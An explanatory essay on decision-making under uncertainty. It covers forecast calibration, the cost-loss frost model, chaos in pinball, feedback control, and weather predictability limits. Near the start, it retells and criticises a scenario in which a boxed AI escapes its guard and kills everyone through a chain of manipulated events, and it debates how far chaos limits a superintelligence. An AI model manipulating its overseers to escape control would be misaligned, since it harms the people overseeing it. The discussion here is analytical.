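# Does acting well require exact forecasts of the future, or only probabilities?

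## Exact forecasts, probabilities and good decisions

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program. A forecast is a statement about the future that an agent can use to choose its actions. It can name the outcome, as when an astronomer gives the minute of an eclipse, or give only the probability of each outcome, as when a weather service puts the chance of rain at 30%. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, gives a way to calculate how much an agent loses by having only probabilities instead of an exact forecast.

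The size of that loss matters to several arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, retells a story that circulates among people who worry about such systems. An AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly alters its guard's tone of voice in the guard's next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends in everyone's death. The plan works only if the AI knows in advance what each person in the chain will do. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something that no intelligence can predict, but adds that few people rest their case on such a story. Other writers conclude from the same limits on prediction that people with good software could compete with any AI in long-term planning. AI Impacts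 thinks that inference goes too far.

Both arguments assume that success depends heavily on certainty about the future. In the boxed-AI story, a plan needs certainty at every step. In the opposite argument, losing certainty means losing most of the advantage that intelligence gives.

### Laplace's calculating intelligence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known description of complete foresight in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew, at a single instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that could do calculations of any size. For such a mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". He based this on the principle that every event has a cause. In his view, a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's orbit, and the two look different only because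 of human ignorance.

Laplace cited astronomy as evidence that people could move some way towards this ideal. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace counted this prediction as confirmed. Even so, he thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he had described.

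Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, connect this picture to present-day assumptions about superintelligence, which they define as a system with arbitrarily great mental powers that still obeys the laws of physics. They reason that if the world were as predictable as Laplace suggests, a sufficiently intelligent agent could excel at anything. They reject that premise because every measurement has some error, and in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow into large ones, that error soon ruins the forecast. They conclude that intelligence becomes much less useful, though not useless, wherever it cannot improve predictions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that a capable AI would simply make plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. The objection has force, because showing that some forecasts are impossible does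 not establish that good plans need them.

Most of Laplace's essay is about how to reason without complete foresight. He says that probability reflects partly what a person knows and partly what the person does not know. In his example, one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. Someone who has no idea which urn holds the black balls should put the chance of drawing a black ball from C at one third. If that person learns that A holds white balls, the chance rises to one half, and if they learn that B does too, it becomes a certainty, even though the contents of C have not changed.

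### Three kinds of forecast

An exact forecast gives the one outcome that will occur and is always correct. Laplace's intelligence would make only exact forecasts. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each possible outcome, such as 40% for frost and 60% for no frost. A best-guess forecast gives a single outcome, either the most likely one or the average, and leaves out the uncertainty.

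A best guess and an exact forecast can both be worded "no frost tonight". A reader can distinguish them only by checking the record, because the best guess will sometimes be wrong, and the wording doesn't show how often. An average can leave out just as much information. A forecaster who predicts a low of 2°C may be sure of a mild night or may think anything between −3°C and 7°C could happen, and a fruit grower would want to know which.

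Real forecasters and agents are bounded, meaning they have limited information, time and computing power. They are uncertain about many things they could in principle find out, some with better thermometers and others with a faster computer or more time to think. Irreducible uncertainty is the uncertainty that no available knowledge or reasoning can remove. Heninger and Johnson give the quantum limit on measurement as one source of it. The urns involve none, since looking inside them would answer every question. You can't tell from a forecast of 40% how much of the uncertainty is irreducible. The amount makes no difference to tonight's decision, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking how much better a more intelligent agent could do.

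Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasters should state probabilities, because forecasts generally reduce uncertainty without eliminating it. Such forecasts are hard to judge, because if a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast was neither right nor wrong.

### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

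Probability forecasts can be judged by looking at many of them together. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rained on 31 of them, the forecaster is doing well at that figure. If it rained on 60, the probabilities were far too low.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose frost comes on 10% of nights in some valley. A forecaster who announces this long-run frequency, the base rate, as a 10% chance of frost every evening of the year is perfectly calibrated. But a grower who already knows the base rate learns nothing from the forecast, because it is the same for a clear, still night as for a cloudy one.

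Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation of 10,000 forecasts to show that a standard calibration check can fail to distinguish an ideal forecaster from worse ones. In each round, the computer drew a number representing the current state of the weather, then drew an outcome scattered around that number. The ideal forecaster saw the current state and gave the correct spread of outcomes around it. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the current state and gave the same wide spread every time, which is equivalent to always quoting the base rate. The check measures where each outcome falls within the predicted spread. For a calibrated forecaster, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the spread, a tenth in the next, and so on. Both forecasters passed, as did two others whose forecasts contained deliberate errors that cancelled out over the full run.

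The base-rate forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities depart from the base rate towards 0% or 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the events, so anyone can be sharp by being reckless. Someone who flips a coin each evening to choose between announcing 0% and 100% makes forecasts that are as sharp as possible but useless. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

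The Brier score combines the two qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and an exact forecaster scores 0. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that the chance of rain is 30%. Announcing 30% gives an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Announcing 10% to sound more confident gives a worse average of 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, and announcing 50% also gives 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if, as here, no other announcement has a better average score than the forecaster's true belief.

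A calibrated forecaster's Brier score equals the score for always quoting the base rate, minus the average squared distance between the forecaster's probabilities and the base rate. This average measures sharpness, so among calibrated forecasters the sharpest has the best score. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) extends this result to other ways of scoring, provided that the forecasts are calibrated in a suitably strict sense.

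### What it means to act well

A good score is worth having only if it leads to better choices, and the usual standard for choices is expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, take each possible result, multiply its value to the agent by its probability, and add up the products. The agent should choose the action with the highest total. In symbols, if *p*(*s*) is the probability of outcome *s* and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking action *a* when *s* occurs, then

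EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), summed over all outcomes *s*.

Laplace stated an early version of the expected-value rule as a guide to the conduct of life. In one of his examples, Paul receives two francs if a coin lands heads on the first throw, and five francs if it first lands heads on the second. The fair price to play is 2 × ½ + 5 × ¼ = 2.25 francs.

Laplace also saw that a franc is worth more to a person who owns a hundred than to a millionaire. Following a proposal by Daniel Bernoulli, he calculated that a player with 100 francs who stakes 50 on a fair coin toss is in a position worth only about 87 francs, although the average result is still 100. "Utility" refers to what a result is worth to the agent, which need not match the sum of money.

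Acting well means choosing well given what the agent could have known at the time, so a good decision can turn out badly. Someone who refuses an even-money bet that a die will show six has chosen correctly, even if the six comes up.

### A grower and the frost

Suppose that frost destroys a crop worth 100, and that running heaters through the night costs 20 and saves the whole crop. Frost comes on 10% of nights, or 100 nights in 1,000. For simplicity, assume that each night separately puts a new crop at risk and that the grower cares only about the average cost.

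A grower who knows only the base rate does better by never heating than by heating every night. Heating every night costs 20 a night, while never heating loses 100 crops in 1,000 nights, an average cost of 10 a night.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 40% chance of frost on one night in five and 2.5% on the others. Over 1,000 nights, frost comes on 80 of the 200 nights rated at 40% and on 20 of the 800 rated at 2.5%, so the total is still 100. Heating costs 20, and the expected loss from not heating is 100 times the probability of frost, so heating is worthwhile whenever that probability exceeds 20%. The grower therefore heats on the 200 riskier nights, at a cost of 4,000, and leaves the heaters off on the other 800, losing 20 crops worth 2,000 in total. Together these come to 6,000, an average of 6 a night.

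An exact forecast would let the grower heat on the 100 frosty nights and no others. That costs 2,000, or 2 a night.

The last possibility is a best guess from the same information. The chance of frost never rises above 40%, so the best guess is always "no frost". A grower who follows it never heats and loses 10 a night.

| Forecast | What the grower does | Brier score | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
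| Base rate (always 10%) | Never heats | 0.09 | 10 |
| Best guess (always "no frost") | Never heats | 0.10 | 10 |
| Probabilities (40% or 2.5%) | Heats on the 40% nights | 0.0675 | 6 |
| Exact | Heats only on frosty nights | 0 | 2 |

Exact knowledge would save the grower 8 a night compared with using the base rate, and the probabilities save half of that, 4. Rounding the probabilities to a best guess eliminates their saving.

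The best guess is nevertheless correct on 900 nights out of 1,000. If the grower's choice to heat counts as a prediction of frost, the grower is correct on only 860: the 80 heated nights when frost came and the 780 unheated nights that stayed mild. On 120 nights the grower heats but no frost comes, and on 20 nights frost kills an unprotected crop. Each of those 140 decisions was right when the grower made it. The policy makes more mistakes than the best guess but costs 40% less, because it wastes fuel on more nights in order to lose fewer crops.

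Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. In *Predictability and economic value*, written at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Richardson derives the general rule that users should take precautions when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Each user has a different ratio and so a different threshold. A forecast that gives only a best guess of whether the event will happen in effect sets the threshold at 50% for everyone. That works for users whose ratio is near one half, but fails those for whom a missed event is much worse than a false alarm.

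Such users seem to be common. Richardson collects estimates of the ratio from earlier studies: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. By these estimates, the grower's ratio of 0.2 is high, and a real orchard owner should act on a much smaller chance of frost. A forecaster limited to yes or no can try to help such users by deliberately over-predicting the event. A guide to checking forecasts hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that this may be justified for a rare event, such as fog at an airport, when a miss is very costly. If the forecaster gives a probability instead, each user can make that adjustment for themselves.

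The model simplifies by putting a number on every loss and assuming that only the long-run average matters. A grower who would go bankrupt after losing one crop should heat at probabilities below 20%, for the reason Laplace gave about the player with 100 francs. This lowers the threshold, but the grower still needs a probability to compare with it.

### What an exact forecast is worth

The value of an exact forecast is how much better an agent would do, on average, if it knew the outcome before acting. In the notation used above,

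Value = Σ *p*(*s*) × [max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of [Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)].

In the first term, the agent learns the outcome and picks the best action for it, and the formula averages over the outcomes it might learn. In the second, the agent must pick one action for all outcomes. For the grower with only the base rate, the first term is −2 and the second is −10, so the value is 8 a night, which is the most any frost forecast can be worth to that grower.

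For a grower who already has the calibrated probabilities, the value of an exact forecast falls to an average of 4 a night, but it varies widely between nights. On a 40% night, the grower would otherwise pay 20 for heating, and exact knowledge would cut the average cost to 8, a gain of 12. On a 2.5% night, the gain is only 2. How much of this gain any forecaster could deliver depends on how much of the uncertainty is irreducible.

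The share that probabilities capture is not fixed at a half. It changes with the cost of heating, even when the weather and the forecaster stay the same:

| Cost of heating | Base rate | Best guess | Probabilities | Exact | Share of the exact forecast's value that probabilities capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 67% |
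| 20 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 29% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0% |

When heating costs 50, even a 40% chance of frost does not justify heating, so these probabilities never change what the grower does, although an exact forecast would still save 5 a night. When heating costs 2, the grower heats every night whatever the probability. Trusting the best guess is harmful at the two lowest costs. The grower would lose 10 a night by trusting it, but would pay only 2 or 5 by relying on the base rate and heating every night.

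The same pattern appears in real forecasts. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared ECMWF's single most detailed forecast of rain over Europe with the probabilities from its ensemble, a set of many forecasts run side by side. They scored both on a scale where the base rate scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 1. The probabilities were worth more than the single forecast at every cost-loss ratio, and for users with very high or very low ratios, the single forecast was worth less than the base rate. For frost, Baquet, Halter and Conklin (1976), in *The Value of Frost Forecasting*, simulated orchard operators' decisions and valued the US weather service's forecasts of the time at $5.39 per acre per day, about 63% of the $8.57 that perfect forecasts would have been worth.

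Suppose a large group of growers has cost-loss ratios spread evenly between 0 and 1. Richardson reports that if a set of probabilities improves on the base rate's Brier score by some percentage, the group's total saving is that same percentage of what exact forecasts would save it. In the frost example, the score falls from 0.09 to 0.0675, an improvement of 25%, so the group would get a quarter of the benefit of exact forecasts, while the grower whose heating costs 20 gets half.

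The formula also gives an exact forecast zero value when the same action is best whatever happens, because learning the outcome then never changes the choice. CAWCR's guide mentions a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always correct but has little value, since hardly anyone would have planned for rain. A forecast can also have no value when the outcome is hard to guess. If fuel for the heaters costs 110 a night, more than the crop is worth, the grower leaves them off even when frost is certain, and so has no reason to pay for a forecast on a night when frost is as likely as not.

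## Pinball: controlling what cannot be predicted for long

The grower makes one decision each evening and can't correct it afterwards. Many agents can act, see what happens and act again, so they may not need to predict nearly so far ahead. Pinball shows how much difference this makes. A steel ball rolls around a sloping table among bumpers, ramps and targets that score points. The player hits it back up the table with flippers, small bats near the bottom, and loses it if it gets past them.

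Heninger (2023) used pinball to argue that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. He calculated how quickly a tiny error in the ball's position grows, and concluded that nobody could predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger simplifies the table to three disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm wide. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player launches the ball once and tries to keep it bouncing among the disks as long as possible. A real machine is more complicated, and Heninger reasons that it must be even harder to predict.

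Suppose the ball is a small distance *d* to one side of where the player thinks it is, but is travelling in the expected direction. The error grows in three steps:

1. The ball hits the disk slightly away from the expected point. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different way there. For a disk of radius *R*, the difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*, measured in radians.
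2. The ball rebounds like light from a mirror, so tilting the surface by some angle turns the ball's path by twice that angle. The real path and the expected path now separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. The ball crosses a gap of at least *L* before it reaches the next disk. By then the two paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart.

With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After *N* bounces, a starting error of *d*₀ grows to at least 5ᴺ × *d*₀. Heninger starts with an error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m. Since 5¹² is about 2.4 × 10⁸, the error after 12 bounces is about 2.4 cm.

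| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

An error of 24 mm is larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of one may miss it entirely.

By the same formula, knowing the ball's position to within 2 cm after *N* bounces requires a starting error below 2 cm divided by 5ᴺ, so each further bounce needs a measurement five times more precise. A player who can place the ball to within a millimetre loses track of it after two bounces. Placing it to within a micrometre, a thousand times more precisely, adds only about four more bounces. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than people can, but it would soon reach the same limit.

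He puts that limit at the width of an atom and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the rule in quantum mechanics that fixing an object's position more precisely makes its momentum less certain. But the principle allows far greater precision for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80 g ball moving at 1 m/s, the errors in position and sideways speed must multiply to at least 7 × 10⁻³⁴ m²/s. The best compromise leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ m at the next disk, and we would then lose track of the ball after about 22 bounces. The width of an atom is still a sensible limit in practice, because the ball and disks consist of atoms that jostle with heat. The correction also barely affects the argument, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

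A full quantum calculation would not fix the forecast either. Heninger explains that it gives a probability of finding the ball in each place, and that these probabilities spread out as fast as the ordinary error grows, until the ball could be almost anywhere.

The game is chaotic because tiny differences grow, which doesn't require randomness. Each bounce obeys simple geometry, and someone who knew the starting position exactly could trace the whole path with a straightedge and compass. But chaos limits the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast beats the base rate. Probabilities may still be available beyond that horizon. Heninger and Johnson point out that in simple chaotic systems the statistics of the motion stay predictable even when the motion does not, although in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably.

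### How good players keep the ball

Heninger himself raises an obvious objection, that some people are much better at pinball than others. He observes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. They try to avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic. He finds this rather boring to watch, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

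Catching the ball on a flipper removes the accumulated prediction error. Whatever route the ball took, it is now at rest in a known place, and the player has to predict only one short trip from there.

Pinball players give similar accounts. In centaur's forum thread about the essay, titled *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball (Jeffrey Heninger, 2023)*, one player explained that bumpers began as devices for randomising the ball's path and later became a lure for novices. In Atlas Obscura's *How I (Sort of) Became a Pinball Wizard*, the champion Bowen Kerins advises beginners to pay attention to where they want the ball to go, because most think almost entirely about not losing it. Kerins won the Professional and Amateur Pinball Association's world championship in 1994, 2005 and 2013, which would be unlikely if luck decided the game.

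According to Set Side B's *PAPAPinball's Demonstration of High-Level Addams Family Play*, a player who never missed a shot on a working machine could play indefinitely and score as much as they liked. This is possible only in principle, because real players miss.

How long a real player lasts depends on how often a shot loses the ball. If each shot has a 5% chance of losing it, whatever happened before, the ball lasts 20 shots on average. If practice cuts that risk to a fifth, or 1%, the average rises fivefold to 100 shots. In Heninger's version, cutting the launch error to a fifth adds only one bounce.

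Heninger still thinks unpredictability limits how well people can play. He argues that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy without prediction, and that players avoid the chaos because they cannot predict it. Commenters on LessWrong replied that he had confused predicting a ball with controlling one. His calculation concerns a ball that nobody touches after the launch, and professionals do play consistently well. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay said that experts aim to keep the machine within a range of states that they can still stop it from leaving.

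Heninger is right about the limits of prediction, but the commenters are right about strategy. AI Impacts treats pinball as a task too hard for any intelligence to do well, unlike tic-tac-toe, which people already play almost perfectly, and chess, where there was room to improve on human play. That is a fair description of planning a shot that bounces several times before it returns, but a poor one of scoring points. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI could beat people by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. The best human players already beat everyone else by avoiding those parts. They are still limited by what they can predict, because once the ball is among the bumpers they can only wait and be ready for it.

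### Feedback and short plans

Feedback means observing the result of an action and correcting the next one. A thermostat, for example, might switch a heater on when a room falls below 19°C and off when it passes 21°C. It works because the heater warms the room, and it uses no forecast, exact or probabilistic, of the weather or of who will leave a door open. A timer that runs the heater for 20 minutes every hour depends on a forecast, because someone had to estimate in advance how much heat the room would lose. If a window stays open, the timer keeps the same schedule and the room gets cold.

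Feedback would also let the player control the ball in Heninger's game. Suppose that after every bounce the player could see the ball's position to within 1 mm and push it back towards its intended path. The error would grow to 5 mm by the next disk, where the player would reduce it to 1 mm again, and this could continue indefinitely. Without corrections, a 1 mm error would grow to 2.5 cm after two bounces.

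A thermostat responds only to what has already happened, but some tasks require looking a short way ahead. In receding-horizon control, an agent plans several steps, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. A driver on an unfamiliar road does much the same, planning a path along the visible stretch, steering for a moment and looking again. The later steps of each plan are provisional, so a mistake in them does harm only if it leads to a bad first step.

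The plan must extend far enough ahead for actions to take effect. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. A driver who can't see that far may see an obstacle too late to stop, however often they revise the plan. Knowing every bend for the next 10 km would help little with steering. Controlling a chaotic system this way requires constant attention. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day as the uncertainties grew.

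### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed for control. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern using only small adjustments. Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating paths within its usual range of motion. A system exactly on one of these paths would follow it forever, but the paths are unstable, so the slightest deviation grows and carries the system away.

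An experimenter first records the system's behaviour and finds some of the repeating paths in the data, which doesn't require knowing the system's equations. The experimenter chooses the path that gives the best performance, then measures how deviations from it grow and how they respond to a small change in an adjustable setting. The controller then waits, because the system eventually comes close to the chosen path on its own. When it does, the controller changes the setting slightly so that, by the next observation, the system is on a course back to the path. The controller repeats this adjustment after every observation.

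Suppose deviations grow fivefold between observations, as in pinball, and the controller can shift the system by at most 1 mm. Without correction, a deviation of 0.2 mm would grow to 1 mm, the most the controller can cancel. The controller therefore has to wait until the system comes within 0.2 mm of the path. A weaker controller would have to wait for a closer approach.

Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a simple pair of equations that behaves chaotically. They ran it from 128 random starting points and found that the average wait for the system to come close enough to the target to be controlled grew as they reduced the largest adjustment allowed, roughly as their theory predicted. When they added random disturbances, the system stayed near the target over 1,500 steps except for occasional bursts of chaotic motion, after which the controller had to wait for it to come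 close again. The bursts were rarer when the disturbances were smaller. Experimenters soon used the method on a physical system, switching it between two repeating paths at will.

The controller has to predict only as far as the next observation. Near the target in the Hénon map, a deviation almost doubles at each step, so a forecast of the uncontrolled system soon fails. Correcting at every step stops the error from building up. The same sensitivity lets the controller choose between very different patterns of behaviour with a small push. As Ott and colleagues point out, small adjustments to a system that already repeats stably could change its behaviour only slightly.

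The original method does not apply directly to systems that conserve energy, such as Heninger's frictionless board. *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* extends it to them by calculating, at each point on the path, the directions in which deviations grow and shrink. The nudges must also continue, because a chaotic system stops doing what its controller wants once the two lose contact, as a commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay noted. Some unstable systems can be controlled without being observed. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which a fast vibration can hold upright.

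### When an average forecast is enough

An agent that uses feedback still has to decide how hard to push. In one important class of problems, it can do this using only averages, without the probabilities needed in the frost example. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 established this result, which economists call certainty equivalence. It requires the system to be linear, so that doubling a push doubles its effect, and the loss to be quadratic, so that an error twice as large is four times as bad. The agent can then find the best action by treating every uncertain quantity as if it were certain to equal its average.

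Suppose a boat is 4 m to the right of its course, and the current will carry it further right by an uncertain distance that averages 2 m. The helmsman can steer it *u* metres to the left. The cost is the square of the remaining distance from the course, plus *u*² for the effort. The expected cost is

(6 − *u*)² + *u*² + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the drift, the average squared gap between the drift and its own average. Nothing the helmsman does affects σ², so the best choice is *u* = 3 whether the current is steady or erratic. The expected cost is 19 if σ is 1 m and 43 if σ is 5 m.

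Knowing the full set of probabilities would therefore help the helmsman no more than knowing the average. An exact forecast would still help, because the helmsman could match the steering to the actual drift. The expected cost would then fall to 18 + σ²/2, which is 30.5 instead of 43 with the erratic current.

QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks the result for repeated decisions by raising the size of the random shocks from 0 to 3. In its example, the best correction stays at about 0.52 times the current deviation, while the loss due to uncertainty rises with the square of the shock size. The best action can be calculated in two steps. The first step finds the best action as if the future were known, and the second replaces the unknown values with their best forecasts. Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* shows that a similar split holds for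 a decision maker who distrusts the model and wants a rule that works even if the model is somewhat wrong. The distrust changes only the forecasting step.

The frost example does not meet the conditions for certainty equivalence, because the heaters are either on or off, and the loss jumps from nothing to the whole crop when frost comes instead of growing smoothly with the error. If the low is certain to be 2°C, the grower should leave the heaters off. If every low between −3°C and 7°C is equally likely, the average is still 2°C, but the grower should turn the heaters on because the chance of frost is 30%.

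Acting on the average can work very badly in such cases. Another set of lecture notes, also called *Certainty equivalence*, gives an example where an uncertain quantity is almost always −1 but occasionally a large positive number. Its average is 0, a value it never takes. An agent that acts on that average has an expected loss almost three times the lowest possible.

Pinball has the same kind of sudden loss when the ball drains at the bottom of the table, so a player needs to know how likely each shot is to lose the ball. Suppose a shot at one ramp succeeds 95% of the time and scores 1,000 points, while a shot at another succeeds 80% of the time and scores 3,000. A missed shot scores nothing and loses the ball. A player who always shoots at the first ramp will average 19 successful shots before missing, for 19,000 points. At the second ramp, the average is 4 successful shots, for 12,000 points.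 The player can choose between the ramps by knowing the probability of making each shot, without forecasting where the ball will be a minute later.

### Fatal errors and late observations

Feedback helps only if the agent survives its first mistake. A skydiver who discovers in mid-air that their only parachute is badly packed cannot repack it. The player in Heninger's simplified game cannot correct a mistake either, because the launch is the only move. In such cases the agent has to make a good decision in advance, and without an exact forecast it needs to know the probability of disaster. It can also make the first mistake survivable, as skydivers do by carrying a reserve parachute.

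Feedback also fails if the observation comes too late. If the player who can correct the ball to within 1 mm could act only after every second bounce, the error would reach 2.5 cm before each correction, and the ball might already have missed a disk. Some systems change too quickly for a controller to measure them, calculate a nudge and apply it in time. For such systems, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, proposed calculating each nudge one or more cycles before it is due, and they demonstrated the method numerically on the Hénon map.

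The extra time requires a longer forecast. If errors grow fivefold in each cycle, the measurement must be five times finer for every additional cycle of delay to keep the system equally close to its path. In Heninger's game, a player who saw the ball's position 12 bounces late would have to measure it to within the width of an atom to know which disk it was about to hit.

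## Weather: acting on probabilities

Farmers and road managers can't change the weather, only prepare for it, and they often have to decide how days before it arrives. How well they do depends on how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather and on how they use uncertain forecasts.

### Lorenz and the two-week limit

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied a simple set of equations for convection, in which warm parts of a fluid rise and cool parts sink. As in pinball, slightly different starting states can lead to considerably different later ones. Lorenz showed that this kind of instability is normal in systems that never repeat themselves exactly, such as the atmosphere. Lorenz (1982) later pointed out that this result shows forecasts must eventually become very uncertain, but doesn't establish how soon that happens.

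In a system like the 1963 one, as on Heninger's pinball table, better measurements always make it possible to predict further ahead. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that this may not be true of the atmosphere. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and errors in the small motions grow quickly and spread to the larger ones.

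Suppose errors take 5 days to spread from motions 1,000 km across to the largest weather patterns, 2.5 days to spread from motions 500 km across to those 1,000 km across, and half as long for each further halving in size. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never exceeds 10. Measuring smaller motions would add less and less time, and no instrument could extend the forecast beyond ten days. Whether the real total is finite depends on how much energy the small motions carry. If it is, an observer could not distinguish the atmosphere from a random system, even though its equations contain no randomness. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* in Physics Today, Lorenz meant this finite limit when he described the butterfly effect in a 1972 talk.

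Lorenz used a simple model to estimate the limit at slightly over two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. More detailed models have since given limits of about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. These limits apply to the weather on a particular day, while averages over weeks or seasons can stay predictable for longer.

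Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that large-scale errors, rather than small motions, may often be the main limit on regional forecasts in practice, in which case better observations could help.

### Thirty-day forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim argue that large-scale weather may be predictable for much longer than two weeks. They used GraphCast, an AI model that learned from past weather to predict the next six hours. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a longer forecast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they did the following:

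1. They ran GraphCast from a standard reconstruction of the weather at that time.
2. They compared the forecast with what the weather actually did.
3. They calculated how each number in the starting conditions affected the error, and adjusted them all slightly to reduce it.
4. They repeated this many times, then lengthened the forecast by three days and started again.

At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than the originals, and at least 77% less in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the process to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, which requires a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal weather. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

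Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the second step uses the weather they predict. Similarly, a pinball player could use a film of the ball to work out which launch best explains its path, but this would not help with the next ball. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find the better starting conditions in real time, but they claim that such conditions exist. They reason that if small motions ruined every large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should produce a good 30-day forecast of the real atmosphere.

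But adjusting the starting conditions may also compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Their follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), reports that adjusting GraphCast itself, with the original starting conditions, improved the forecasts by a similar amount. A better fit therefore doesn't show whether the error was in the starting conditions or the model. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both, but accepted changes to the starting conditions only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, so the method may be able to separate the two kinds of error.

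*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. AI weather models learn from data that leave out small, fast motions, and tiny errors grow too slowly in the models' forecasts. The researchers tested the link between the missing data and the slow error growth on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model that learned only from widely spaced readings of the slow variables forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. A model that learned from complete data reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

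Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and lacked the butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something closer to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. The researchers conclude that AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without the errors those motions bring.

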